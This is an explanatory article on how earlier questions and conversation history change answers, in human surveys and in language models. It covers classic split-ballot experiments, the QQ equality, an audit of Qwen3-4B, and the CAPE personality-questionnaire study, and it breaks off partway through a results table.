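# How earlier questions and conversation change the preferences language models state

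## Order effects in human surveys, and how earlier text reaches a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Researchers now give these models the same kinds of questionnaires they give people, about moral values, politics, personality, or which of two outcomes is preferable. They treat the answers as evidence of the preferences a model states, and sometimes of the preferences it has. But a model's answer can change depending on what came earlier in the conversation, including other questions and its own replies.

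A *question-order effect* is a change in the answers to one questionnaire item (a single question or statement) caused by the items before it. Survey researchers have studied these effects in people since the 1940s, and researchers who study language models use many of the same terms and designs.

### The reporters experiment

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, two American survey researchers, asked the public two questions about press freedom. One was whether the United States should let Communist newspaper reporters from other countries come in and "send back to their papers the news as they see it" (as reprinted in *Question Order Effects*, a web article on survey design by the company Fish.Dog). The other was whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters in on the same terms. Respondents' answers to both questions differed depending on which one they heard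 first.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, and Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, later reanalysed their data. The two order headings in his table contradict his own text and look swapped. With the headings corrected to match the text, his counts yield these percentages:

| Share answering yes | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
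|---|---|---|
| The US should admit Communist reporters | 57% | 76% |
| Russia should admit American reporters | 66% | 83% |

The groups numbered 174 and 170, so the standard error of each gap is about 5 points. The gaps of 19 and 17 points are more than three times that.

The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness, which holds that two parties in the same position deserve the same treatment. Lorenz (1995), in *Question Order and Fair Play*, ties the effect to pairs of complementary or competing opinion questions at the same level of specificity, and the reporters pair fits that description. An American who is asked the Communist question first can answer it from a dislike of Communism, but one who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will find a refusal harder to justify. The norm also applies when the order is reversed, since someone who has just refused to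 admit Communist reporters can hardly insist that Russia admit American ones.

Smith's breakdown shows that question order mattered mostly among people who refused to admit Communist reporters. Of these, 40% wanted Russia to admit American reporters if that question came first, but only 22% did if they had already refused the Communists. Among people willing to admit Communist reporters, nearly everyone wanted access for Americans in either order (99% and 96%). So the second answer depended on how people had answered the first question, and merely mentioning the topic had little effect. Smith calls this a conditional order effect. He also notes that the order changes how many people refuse the Communists, so the two groups of refusers are not the same kind of people.

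The pattern also appears with other subjects. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes a 1982 American survey in which 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of compulsory national service for young men when asked about men first, compared with 33.1% when asked about young women first. The drop came mostly or wholly from people who opposed service for women. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2020) asked an even-handedness pair of questions to 25,640 respondents in the United States and eleven other countries. They found the effect in the countries that met the conditions they had set in advance. Its strength varied with the countries' cultural characteristics but not with education.

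### Priming, assimilation and contrast

Even-handedness gives the respondent a reason to change an answer. *Priming* is an effect of earlier material that brings an idea to mind without giving a reason for a particular answer. The standard demonstration is a 1988 study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, who asked students about their dating and about their happiness with life as a whole. The two answers were barely correlated when the general question came first, but strongly correlated when the dating question came first. The dating question had brought dating to mind, so the students judged their lives as a whole partly by it.

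An earlier question can move a later answer towards what it brought to mind, which is called *assimilation*, or away from it, which is called *contrast*. Pew Research Center defines the two by outcome, with assimilation making the responses to two questions more alike and contrast making them differ more. The standard example of assimilation is a 1997 Gallup poll on the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. The Journalist's Resource reports another case, on affirmative action. Americans were more likely to support programs for racial minorities after a question about programs for women, and less likely to support programs for women after a question about racial minorities.

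Dating and life satisfaction also form a *part-whole* pair, since one question asks about part of what the other covers. The effect in such pairs can go in either direction. Respondents may use the part as a sample of the whole, which yields assimilation. Or they may assume that the questioner has already covered the part and now wants to hear about everything else, so they leave it out. Strack and his colleagues found a much weaker link between dating and happiness when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair, which fits the second explanation.

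Larger surveys show both outcomes. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, a question about marital happiness came either just before or just after one about general happiness. Among people who rated their marriage very happy, 56.1% called themselves very happy overall if the marriage question came first, and 47.5% if it came second. Among the less happily married, the difference was under 3 points. Smith's explanation is that the unhappily married had no marital bliss to carry over to the general question. He notes that Schuman and Presser got a contrary result from a similar experiment.

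Subtraction is the more likely explanation for the result of a British experiment on driving. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that when the question about driving standards in general came first, 34% of respondents said standards had fallen, compared with 27% when it followed a question about younger drivers. Answers about younger drivers were the same in either order, and only respondents aged 45 or over showed the shift. Presumably they had already criticized young drivers, so they answered the general question with everyone else in mind. But Kalton and his co-workers found the opposite effect in another experiment of this type.

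One order effect, in a pair of survey questions about abortion, is well established, but its cause is still unresolved. Fewer people support legal abortion for a woman who simply wants no more children (the general question) if they are first asked about abortion for a birth defect. Schuman and Presser attributed this to subtraction, meaning that people who approve in the case of a defect set that case aside when they answer the general question. But Smith found that support on the general question fell by 12.8 points among people who disapproved in the case of a defect, and so had nothing favourable to subtract, compared with 13.1 points among those who approved. He proposes instead that the first question changes how people understand the second, either by making plain that it involves no special circumstances or by making the general reason look weak beside a birth defect. Stark and colleagues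 later found the effect even in some countries that did not meet their precondition for subtraction or contrast.

### The split ballot, and how often order matters

All these comparisons use the *split-ballot* design. The researcher randomly divides a sample into two groups, asks one group item A then item B, asks the other B then A, and compares the answers. Random division makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference must come from the order. Each order needs different people because someone who has heard item A can't answer item B as if they hadn't.

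A split ballot has two limits. First, it can show that two question orders produce different answers, but not which order is right. Opinion questions have no outside record to check against, as Kalton and Schuman point out, so the research tests consistency and seldom identifies the best form of a question. Second, it measures an average, so shifts in opposite directions cancel and the net change understates how much the order moved individuals. In one experiment that Smith reanalysed, items about alienation (for example, that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer) came before a question on confidence in major companies. Confidence dropped by 22.9 points among people in the middle of the alienation scale and rose by 11.5 among those with no alienation, though that group was small.

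Order effects are less common than the famous cases suggest. Kalton and Schuman write that many experiments found none, even for questions close in subject. Two searches examined questions that had not been chosen because an effect seemed likely. Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude items in a 1971 Detroit survey whose context had varied because of unrelated experiments. Eight differed significantly, two more than chance would produce, and they judged three to be real. Smith did the same for 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey and judged six to be real. Together, the searches found roughly one unplanned effect in every 40 to 60 questions.

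Smith thinks this estimate is too low because the surveys kept blocks of related items, such as seven questions on abortion, in a fixed order. Order effects are most likely between neighbouring items on related topics, so both searches left out the items where they would have found the most effects. He suspects that effects within such scales are "rather common, probably even typical". The same reasoning applies to any questionnaire on a single theme, including psychological questionnaires, which consist almost entirely of such scales.

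The size of the effect varies just as much. Answers to the reporters pair shift by nearly 20 points, answers about driving standards shift by 7, and many pairs show no detectable shift. Earlier questions can also change factual reports. In an American crime survey, people who first answered attitude questions about crime and policing reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than people who did not. The first group may have remembered more, or may have wanted to be useful to the interviewer.

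Distance between the items also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Some experimenters put unrelated questions between the two items and found the effect just as strong. Others found that it disappeared, and a meta-analysis that Smith cites concludes that intervening items weaken it. Smith also found cases in which only answers to the first item of a later scale changed. For example, alienation items lowered respondents' confidence in the first of thirteen institutions but not in the other twelve.

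### How a chat model uses a conversation

People remember earlier questions, but a chat model has no memory between calls. Each time a user sends a message, the software around the model gives it the whole transcript again as a single input, with any system instructions at the top. Products that seem to remember a user from past conversations typically insert stored notes into that input. Researchers call everything in the input the *context*. A *fresh context* is a new conversation that contains no earlier items or answers, so the model has no access to them.

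The model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Before the model's raw scores are turned into probabilities, the program divides them by a setting called *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the most likely token, while a high one gives less likely tokens a better chance. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the context, with no change to its parameters.

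Write x for an item, y for an answer and c for earlier text. The basic comparison is then between

P(y | x, nothing before) and P(y | x, c).

Earlier text has influenced a model's answer if the probability of that answer differs with and without the text. The version without it has no earlier items, answers or conversation. It usually keeps the system instructions, which have to be the same in both versions.

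When c contains an earlier question A, it normally contains the model's answer to A as well, and that answer can vary from run to run. The probability of answering y to item B after item A is therefore an average over the possible earlier answers a:

P(y | A, then B) = Σ P(a | A) × P(y | A, a, B).

The reporters data fit the same formula. With the Communist question first, 57.5% said yes to it, and 99.0% of those also said yes to the American question. Of the 42.5% who said no to the Communist question, 21.6% said yes to the American one. The total yes rate for the American question is therefore 0.575 × 0.990 + 0.425 × 0.216, or about 0.66, which matches the table. Smith could only observe people's first answers, but an experimenter working with a model can write the first answer into the transcript. Half the runs can contain a "yes" and half a "no", even though the model may never have produced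 that answer itself. This separates the effect of the question from the effect of the reply. Survey respondents also can't answer item B even twice in a fresh context, while the same model can do so thousands of times.

At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a study that records only the chosen answer can miss a large shift in probability or exaggerate a small one. Suppose earlier text lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55. The model still answers "yes" every time, and the study finds no effect. If the probability falls further, to 0.45, every answer becomes "no".

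### Evidence that position and earlier text matter causally

Most current chat models use *attention*, an operation that lets the model's computation at one token draw on other tokens. In the common *decoder-only* design, attention is causal, meaning each token can draw only on tokens before it. The model computes an internal representation of each token, which later tokens can use but not change.

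In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice reading tests with the same words arranged in two orders. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, almost exactly what the models scored with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee traced the gap to the models' architecture. Older encoder-only models, in which every token can draw on every other, had practically no gap. Blocking the options from attending to the passage lowered accuracy by 26.8 points when the passage came first. When the options came first, repeating them after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the gap by about half, since the reasoning comes after the passage and options and can draw on both. Unfamiliarity with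 the options-first format explained little of the gap, because up to five worked examples in that format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options didn't explain it either, because the models could repeat them at least as well in that format as in the other.

These are reading tests with correct answers, on fairly small models, and a 15-point loss of accuracy does not predict any particular shift in a stated value. But the same mechanism applies when models state preferences. In a conversation that asks A and then B, the model processes A before it has seen B, then processes B with A in its context. Reversing the order changes the computation even if the wording stays the same. The answer to A therefore cannot depend on B if B comes later in the chat, though it can if the experimenter pastes in the whole questionnaire at the start.

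In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in longer dialogues where a user states requirements, such as a time or a place, and the model must later issue a search that respects them. When they blocked later positions from attending to the words in which the user had stated the relevant value, the share of correct values fell from 47–61% across the models to 20–24%. Blocking an equally long stretch elsewhere in the dialogue changed almost nothing. They also replaced the internal representation of the original mention with one from a matched dialogue that named a different value, and every model's preference switched to that value.

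Their result on corrections is more relevant to questionnaires. When the user changed a requirement partway through, the outdated mention lost a bit more than half of its influence by their measure, but it still had a good deal. Four turns after the change, the old mention influenced four of the eight models more than the new one did. If preferences behave like booking details, which is uncertain, then an instruction to disregard the earlier questions would weaken their influence, but only removing the text would eliminate it.

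### Question order and option order

The similarly named *option-order effect* is a different effect, in which the order or labels of an item's own answer options change the answers people or models give, such as when "agree" is listed first or last, or labelled A or D. In people it tends to be small. Kalton and Schuman describe a slight tendency to favour the first option on a written list. The evidence is mixed for options read aloud. Some older examples favour the last option, but one set of four experiments found a gain of around 2% for the first. Language models can also be sensitive to option order. Ok and Lee cite two studies from 2024 in which rearranging the options changed models' test scores considerably.

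Asking each item in a new conversation removes the effects of question order, but not a preference for option A, because the options are part of the item. Shuffling the options within each item leaves the influence of earlier items in place. The two effects can also combine. A model that tends to choose option A will produce a transcript with many A's, and a long run of A's may itself make the next A more likely, apart from any preference for the letter. Experimenters can deliberately vary both question order and option order in a planned set of orders.

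### Possible routes of influence

If P(y | x, c) differs from P(y | x, nothing before), the earlier text affected the model's answer, but the difference doesn't explain how. Survey researchers have the same problem. Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering into four steps (interpreting the question, retrieving memories, forming a judgment, and selecting a response) and hold that earlier questions can affect each one, but Smith doubts that experiments can easily tell the steps apart. For models, five routes from earlier text to an answer are worth separating because each leads to different predictions.

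The simplest way earlier text can affect a model's answer is through copying. If the last ten answers in a transcript were all "4", in-context learning continues the pattern. Copying should follow the label regardless of content, so the model should still answer "4" when the next item says the reverse of the one before.

Consistency with an earlier answer depends on that answer's content. A model that had agreed that people should obey the law would then disagree with a reversed version of the statement, whichever number or letter stood for disagreement. Even-handedness is a related kind of consistency, in which the model applies the same principle to two different parties.

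Earlier questions may also make a survey recognizable as a test, since forty questions about worry in a row resemble a personality inventory more than a single question does. Training data contain a lot of text about what counts as a good score on such inventories. If this happens, the number and type of earlier questions should affect later answers more than the model's earlier answers do, and the later answers should shift towards what is socially desirable.

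Earlier text can set a tone or a role. A gloomy or joking exchange, or a system instruction to speak as a retired judge, may affect an answer on a subject that never came up. This is the effect most like priming in people, and the clearest test of it uses earlier text unrelated to the question.

The last route is learning from information. If the conversation contains a relevant fact or a good argument, the model's answer may improve in response, and calling that change a bias would be a mistake. If the change comes from learning, a sound argument should change the answer more than a bad one of equal length, and an irrelevant document should not change it at all.

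## Two survey questions asked in both orders

In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with a separate question for each man. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. When the question about each man came first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When it came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore. The gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3, a clear case of assimilation.

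In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) counted how many respondents in this poll gave the two men different ratings. They excluded people who did not answer yes or no to both questions, leaving 447 respondents in one group and 432 in the other.

| Who the respondent called honest | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
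| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **The two answers differ** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

Reversing the question order changed the share of respondents giving each of the four combinations of answers by 2 to 8 points, but the share whose two answers differed hardly changed. With groups of this size, the standard error on that comparison is almost 3 points, so this poll alone can't rule out a real difference of 5 points. The result attracted attention because Wang and Busemeyer had derived it from a theory with no parameters to fit, and because it holds in many other surveys.

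### The QQ equality

Call the two questions A and B. The statistic q_QQ (QQ stands for "quantum question") is the difference between the two orders in how often the answers disagree:

q_QQ = [P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes)] − [P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)]

The first bracket comes from the group that heard A first and the second from the group that heard B first. The *QQ equality* is q_QQ = 0. In the Clinton and Gore poll, q_QQ is −0.003. The equality allows order effects of any size on each question and restricts only how the two answers combine. Ordinary probability theory does not require it, since the brackets describe different people.

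Wang and Busemeyer derive the equality from the mathematics physicists use for measurements whose order matters. A person's opinion can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet. "Yes" and "no" to the Clinton question are two directions at right angles, and "yes" and "no" to the Gore question are the same pair rotated by some angle. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow along that answer's direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, so the person's opinion has changed before the second question. In their illustration, the two pairs are 45 degrees apart, and the starting arrow gives Clinton a 0.70 chance of a yes and Gore 0.96. After either question is answered, the arrow points midway between yes and no on the other, so whichever man comes second has a 0.50 chance of a yes.

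The equality follows from the same picture. After the first answer, the arrow lies along one of the four directions, so the chance that the second answer differs depends only on the angle between the two pairs. That angle is the same in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in spaces with more dimensions.

They need those extra dimensions because the two-dimensional version fits the Clinton and Gore data badly. It predicts that people who said yes first and people who said no first are equally likely to give a different second answer. But when Clinton came first, 8% of those who called him honest gave a different answer about Gore, compared with 38% of those who called him dishonest. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations that the simplest quantum account must satisfy, and gives an example of data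 that meet the QQ equality but fail those equations.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) checked the equality on 72 datasets and reported strong support for it. Seventy of the datasets were national surveys with 651 to 3,006 respondents each, and two were laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, a science news service, the surveys were four Gallup polls and 66 Pew surveys from 2001 to 2011.

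The known exception is a 1999 Gallup poll on whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Respondents' two answers differed 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other. The derivation assumes that only the first answer changes the respondent's opinion before the second question, but the interviewer read out some background on each player just before asking about him. Wang and Busemeyer therefore expected the equality to fail here. This also matters for language models because experimenters often add instructions or a short story between questions.

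In these tests, "holds" means that q_QQ is not significantly different from zero. One of the two laboratory experiments passed with a q_QQ of 0.076 because its groups had only 116 and 108 people. The large surveys provide much better evidence.

### Copying the first answer satisfies it as well

Even if the equality held for a language model, that would not show that the model forms judgments in the same quantum-like way. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a very simple non-quantum process also satisfies the equality exactly.

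In this process, which Kang calls *symmetric repetition*, the second answer copies the first with some fixed probability and otherwise ignores it. Suppose question A has a yes rate of 0.5 when asked first, question B has 0.7, and the chance of copying is 0.2. Then:

- B asked second gets a yes with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66.
- A asked second gets a yes with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54.
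- With A first, the answers disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.40.
- With B first, they disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Each question therefore shows an order effect of 4 points, but q_QQ is still exactly zero. This is because a copied answer never disagrees with the first one, and when there is no copying, the two answers are independent, so their chance of disagreeing does not depend on which came first.

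Small changes to the process break the equality. Suppose a yes is copied with probability 0.4 and a no is never copied, as might happen with a respondent prone to agreeing. With the same starting rates, the answers disagree 44% of the time when A comes first and 36% when B does, so q_QQ is 0.08. A violation counts against the standard quantum account, but Kang notes that more general quantum models can also violate the equality.

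*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to Wang and colleagues by offering copying as a possible explanation of the human data, using a class of repeat-choice models that need only ordinary probability. The simplest kind of copying is not enough, because it can only pull two ratings towards each other. In a 1995 Gallup poll on the honesty of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, two Republican leaders in Congress, asking about one after the other pushed their ratings apart. In a 1996 poll on racial hostility, both answers rose when asked second. Both polls satisfy the equality. Kang also cites a test by Wang and colleagues of a repeat-choice model constrained to satisfy the equality. The model predicts order effects in proportion to the gap between the ratings the two items get when asked about first, but the correlation between the effects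 and the gap in the human data was only 0.04.

The quantum account also has difficulty with repeated questions. People who hear the same question twice usually repeat their answer, even with another question in between. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, 2014) shows that the conventional form of the theory can't account for both this habit and question-order effects. So it isn't settled why people satisfy the equality, and the equality alone was unlikely to reveal how a language model works.

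### Asking a language model in both orders

Kang's July 2026 audit tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small chat model with publicly available parameters, on 18 question pairs. Ten came from old American surveys, three were copies of those with the names changed (for example, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced two American politicians), and five were new, such as one about whether each of two job applicants should get an interview. He found no earlier study that tested the equality on a language model in a real multi-turn conversation.

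The procedure reads the model's probabilities directly, without sampling answers. For the survey question about whether only a few or many white people dislike black people, and its reverse, it runs like this:

1. The program sends the first question as a user's message, with a key above it: A means "a few" and B means "many". It reads the probability that the model's next token is A and the probability that it is B, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1.
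2. It writes "A" into the conversation as the model's reply. In a separate copy of the conversation, it writes "B".
3. It adds the second question to each copy and reads the two probabilities again.
4. It multiplies the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that follow it. This gives the four combinations, as in the Clinton and Gore table.
5. It repeats the first four steps with the questions in the opposite order.
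6. It repeats everything with the key swapped, so that A means "many", then translates the letters back into their meanings and averages the two sets of results.

This takes twelve readings per pair. The five new pairs used the words "Yes" and "No" as labels and had no swap, so they took six.

Writing in both possible replies to the first question makes it possible to measure how the model answers the second, even after a first answer it almost never gives. Measuring each question alone and multiplying the results would not work, because that assumes the first answer has no influence on the second, which is what is being tested. Putting both questions in one message would remove the model's own reply from the conversation.

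Kang ran several checks before looking at the results. Tokens other than the two labels had a combined probability of at most about two in ten million. He also sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order for a few of the question pairs, and the samples agreed with the probabilities.

Those samples led him to a software problem. He had generated them with a *batch size* of 64, meaning that the computer processed 64 separate conversations at once. In a later test on newer software, answers generated one conversation at a time matched the model's computed probabilities, but answers generated in larger batches did not. Kang reran all six sampling checks at batch size one, and every conclusion stayed the same. The problem could not have affected the main results, because he had taken every probability reading at batch size one. But other experimenters who generate thousands of answers in large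 batches could mistake this kind of distortion for an effect of the prompt.

### Thirteen violations and almost no uncertainty

Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q_QQ was within 0.02 of zero. Five of the 18 pairs satisfied it. This standard is stricter than in the human studies, where a q_QQ of 0.076 could pass, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The strictness makes little difference, however, since 11 of the 13 violations were 0.18 or larger.

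The order effects on single questions were also very large. Kang scores each pair's order sensitivity by adding the sizes of the shifts in its two yes rates. The Clinton and Gore poll scores about 0.15, counting only people who answered yes or no. Qwen scored 0.5 or more on 12 of the 18 pairs, with a maximum of 1.37 out of a possible 2, but scored below 0.03 on four pairs.

These numbers need careful reading because of *saturation*, which means that a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Kang called a pair saturated if more than half its readings gave one answer a probability above 0.99. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated by this definition, and all 18 were with the threshold at 0.95.

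A yes rate of 57% in a human survey means that people disagreed. A saturated model gives the same answer almost every time, so its probabilities are little evidence of a spread of opinion. Saturation also makes q_QQ a crude measure. If every answer is certain, the two answers in a given order either always agree or always disagree, so q_QQ can only be −1, 0 or 1 for any one labelling. Whether the equality holds then depends on which answers flip when the order is reversed.

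A pair can pass the test even when question order changes the answers substantially. In one pair, the model answered no to both questions with probability 1 when B came first. When A came first, it answered yes to both with probability 0.387 and no to both with probability 0.613. Each yes rate changed by 39 points, but q_QQ was zero because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

Kang tried to get more varied answers by telling the model to answer as an average adult American survey respondent in the year of the original poll. He could do this for eight pairs, and seven remained saturated. The instruction changed the answers, but the model was about as certain of the new ones as it had been of the old. On one pair, q_QQ went from −0.01 to −1.00, which means the model's two answers now always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

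Drawing more samples from the model would not fix this, because repeated samples come from one model in one state, whereas a survey population contains different people. Kang suggests combining several personas or models in an explicit mixture and using the same mixture for both question orders. He warns that violations in opposite directions can then cancel out, so the results for each persona or model should be reported too.

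The answer labels caused the other large problem. Of the 13 pairs with A and B labels, eight had a q_QQ or an order-sensitivity score that changed by more than 0.3 when the labels were swapped. For four, the conclusion about whether the equality held also changed. The Blair and Brown pair had an order-sensitivity score of 1.56 with one labelling and 0.05 with the other, so a researcher who used only one labelling would have reported either a very large question-order effect or almost none, depending on which they used.

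Averaging over the two labellings stops either one from dominating, but the average may be far from both results. For one pair, q_QQ was −0.56 with the first labelling and +0.92 with the second, and the average was +0.18. The 39-point shift above is also an average, of about 68 points with one labelling and about 9 with the other.

### What the audit can't say about the cause

A shift from almost certain yes to almost certain no is hard to explain as a small change in a nearly even preference. Going from 0.99 to 0.01 divides the odds of a yes by nearly 10,000. But training may have sharpened all the model's probabilities, much as a low temperature does, so a modest change in the underlying leaning could produce an extreme change in the output. Kang lists training as one possible cause of these extreme probabilities, along with the A and B labels, the restriction to two answers, and real strong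 preferences on these questions. His experiment didn't vary these factors separately.

This design also can't distinguish copying a letter from holding a consistent opinion. The key that matches letters to opinions stays the same for both questions in a conversation, so a model that repeats the letter A also repeats the opinion A stands for, whichever labelling is in use. Changing the key between the questions would separate the two explanations.

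Kang compared each answer given second with the answer to the same question given first, but not with an answer given after an irrelevant question, such as one about the weather. That comparison would have shown how much of the shift, if any, came from having an earlier exchange on any subject.

Kang also applied a test from a branch of probability theory that deals with measurements in different contexts. If q_QQ were larger in absolute value than the order-sensitivity score, the order would have changed the link between the two answers by more than the shifts in each answer alone could account for. No pair clearly passed that threshold, and two were too close to call. The violations could therefore be explained by the first exchange directly influencing the second answer, although the test doesn't establish that.

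*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines the source of that influence inside models and concludes that order effects can come from internal processes that differ between models, between successive post-training versions of the same model, and between system prompts. The researchers could weaken the link between a model's earlier and later answers by disabling part of its computation, but in some models this also changed the answers to questions asked alone. If the link varies this much, Kang's results for one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model are a poor guide to other models, including other versions of Qwen.

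### Do models repeat the human effects?

Since Kang reused old survey questions, his results also serve as a rough replication of some classic experiments. The table compares how each answer changed when its question came second instead of first. The human figures are from Wang and Busemeyer, and the Qwen figures average the two labellings.

| Question pair | People | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
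| Honesty of Clinton and of Gore | Clinton up 5 points, Gore down 9 | One up 46 points, the other down 28 |
| White hostility to black people, and the reverse | Both up, by 12 and 10 points | One up 22 points, the other down 19 |
| Affirmative action for racial minorities, and for women | Minorities up 7 points, women down 5 | Less than 1 point on either |

Kang identifies the first pair only by its year and its British copy, but it is evidently the Clinton and Gore pair. The human figures for affirmative action come from a laboratory experiment with 224 participants, though a national survey had found the same pattern. The comparison on racial hostility is loose because Gallup offered three answers and Kang two.

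Even so, the model's answers shifted far more than people's on one pair of questions. On another pair, its answers to the two questions shifted in opposite directions, while people's shifted in the same direction, and on the third its answers didn't shift. The model therefore doesn't look like an exaggerated version of the human respondents. On the racial hostility pair, the shift depended almost entirely on which answer was labeled A. The two shifts added up to less than 1 point when A stood for "a few" and to 82 points when it stood for "many".

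In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch with other survey effects. They tested nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of a survey question and an altered version of it. Some alterations are known to change people's answers, such as reversing the answer options, removing the middle option, or inviting agreement with "Wouldn't you agree that...". Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers much. They sampled 50 answers to each version.

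No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of bias. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to at least some of the harmless misspellings. Even the most human-like model, the largest Llama 2 without chat training, did so in the tests for three of the five biases. Chat versions trained on human feedback were less sensitive than the basic versions to the changes that sway people, and more sensitive to the misspellings. People who are unsure of their opinions are easier to sway with wording, but the models showed no such tendency.

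These models are long out of date, and Tjuatja and colleagues changed the wording and options of single questions, not the order of two questions. But their use of harmless alterations still matters. Without those alterations, they might have mistaken a model's response to a leading question for a human-like bias, when the same model also responded to a typing error. The only comparable check in Kang's audit is the label swap.

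Later studies have varied question order in more than one model or in a full questionnaire. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated a survey experiment that measures how much people care whether affordable housing is near or far away. Putting the near question before the far question changed the study's main estimate by 0.10 for Gemma 3, 0.16 for Mistral and 0.37 for both Llama and Qwen. All four changes were statistically significant. The human change was 0.04 and not significant, but its margin of error was about 0.2 either way, so a human effect as large as Gemma's or Mistral's is possible. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, and its authors don't claim that the models were more sensitive. They report that Qwen matched the human estimate when they combined the two orders, even though its estimate changed with the order.

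*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used Google's Gemini to simulate respondents to a Korean survey on media use, giving it the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. Randomizing the question order reduced the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. For some individual questions, order changed the results by as much as that average error. One of the most affected questions asked about short videos, and in the fixed order it came right after questions about streaming services and YouTube. The model may have left out the viewing it had just reported, as people sometimes do when a general question follows a specific one, but the study didn't test this. With the questions in random order, 60.1% of the simulated respondents watched short videos, still below the 69.8% in the real survey.

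## A personality questionnaire given as one conversation or as separate questions

When a 120-item personality questionnaire is given as one conversation, 119 earlier exchanges can influence the answer to the last item. Many of them are on related subjects, and all are answered on the same scale. Most researchers who give such questionnaires to language models avoid this problem by asking each item in a fresh context. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared this procedure with one long conversation that kept all the earlier questions and answers. They found that conversation history usually made a model's answers more repeatable but also changed the personality those answers described.

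### How the CAPE experiment worked

The questionnaire was the Machine Personality Inventory, a set of 120 short statements taken from tests written for people. Each statement relates to one of the *Big Five* traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model reads a statement about itself, such as "You love to daydream", and chooses one of five options on a graded scale, known as a *Likert scale*, from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate".

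Some items are scored in reverse. Loving to daydream counts towards openness, so A earns 5 points and E earns 1. Not liking poetry counts against it, so A earns 1 point and E earns 5. The score for a trait is the average over its items. If half of a trait's items are reversed, a model that answers A to everything scores exactly 3 on that trait.

Sandhan and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Haiku and three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. To measure how repeatable the answers were, they ran the questionnaire three times in each of six tests. In five of the tests they varied one detail: the temperature, the wording of the options, the order of the options, the instruction, or the wording of the items. In the sixth they changed nothing. They ran all six tests once with each item asked separately and once with the conversation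 history included.

Their simplest measure is the *total agreement rate*, the percentage of items to which the model gives the same answer in all three runs. If 90 of the 120 items match, the rate is 75%. This measure counts a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1, so a second measure averages the difference between runs in scale points.

The other two measures compare patterns of scores. The first smooths each run's scores over four neighbouring items, rescales the run to a standard average and spread, and draws a curve through it with a band of uncertainty. The result is the overlap of the three bands as a share of the total width they cover. The second applies the same procedure to the five trait scores. Rescaling removes differences in overall level, so two runs would match perfectly on either measure even if every score in one were a point higher than in the other.

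### When history made the runs agree

Seven models and five kinds of change give 35 comparisons, excluding the test in which nothing changed. History raised the total agreement rate in 26 of them, lowered it in eight and left it the same in one. The table gives the rates for three of the changes, first with separate items and then with history.

| Model | Three option orders | Three instructions | Three item wordings |
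|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7% → 59.2% | 25.8% → 20.8% | 71.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0% → 90.8% | 52.5% → 32.5% | 54.2% → 85.0% |
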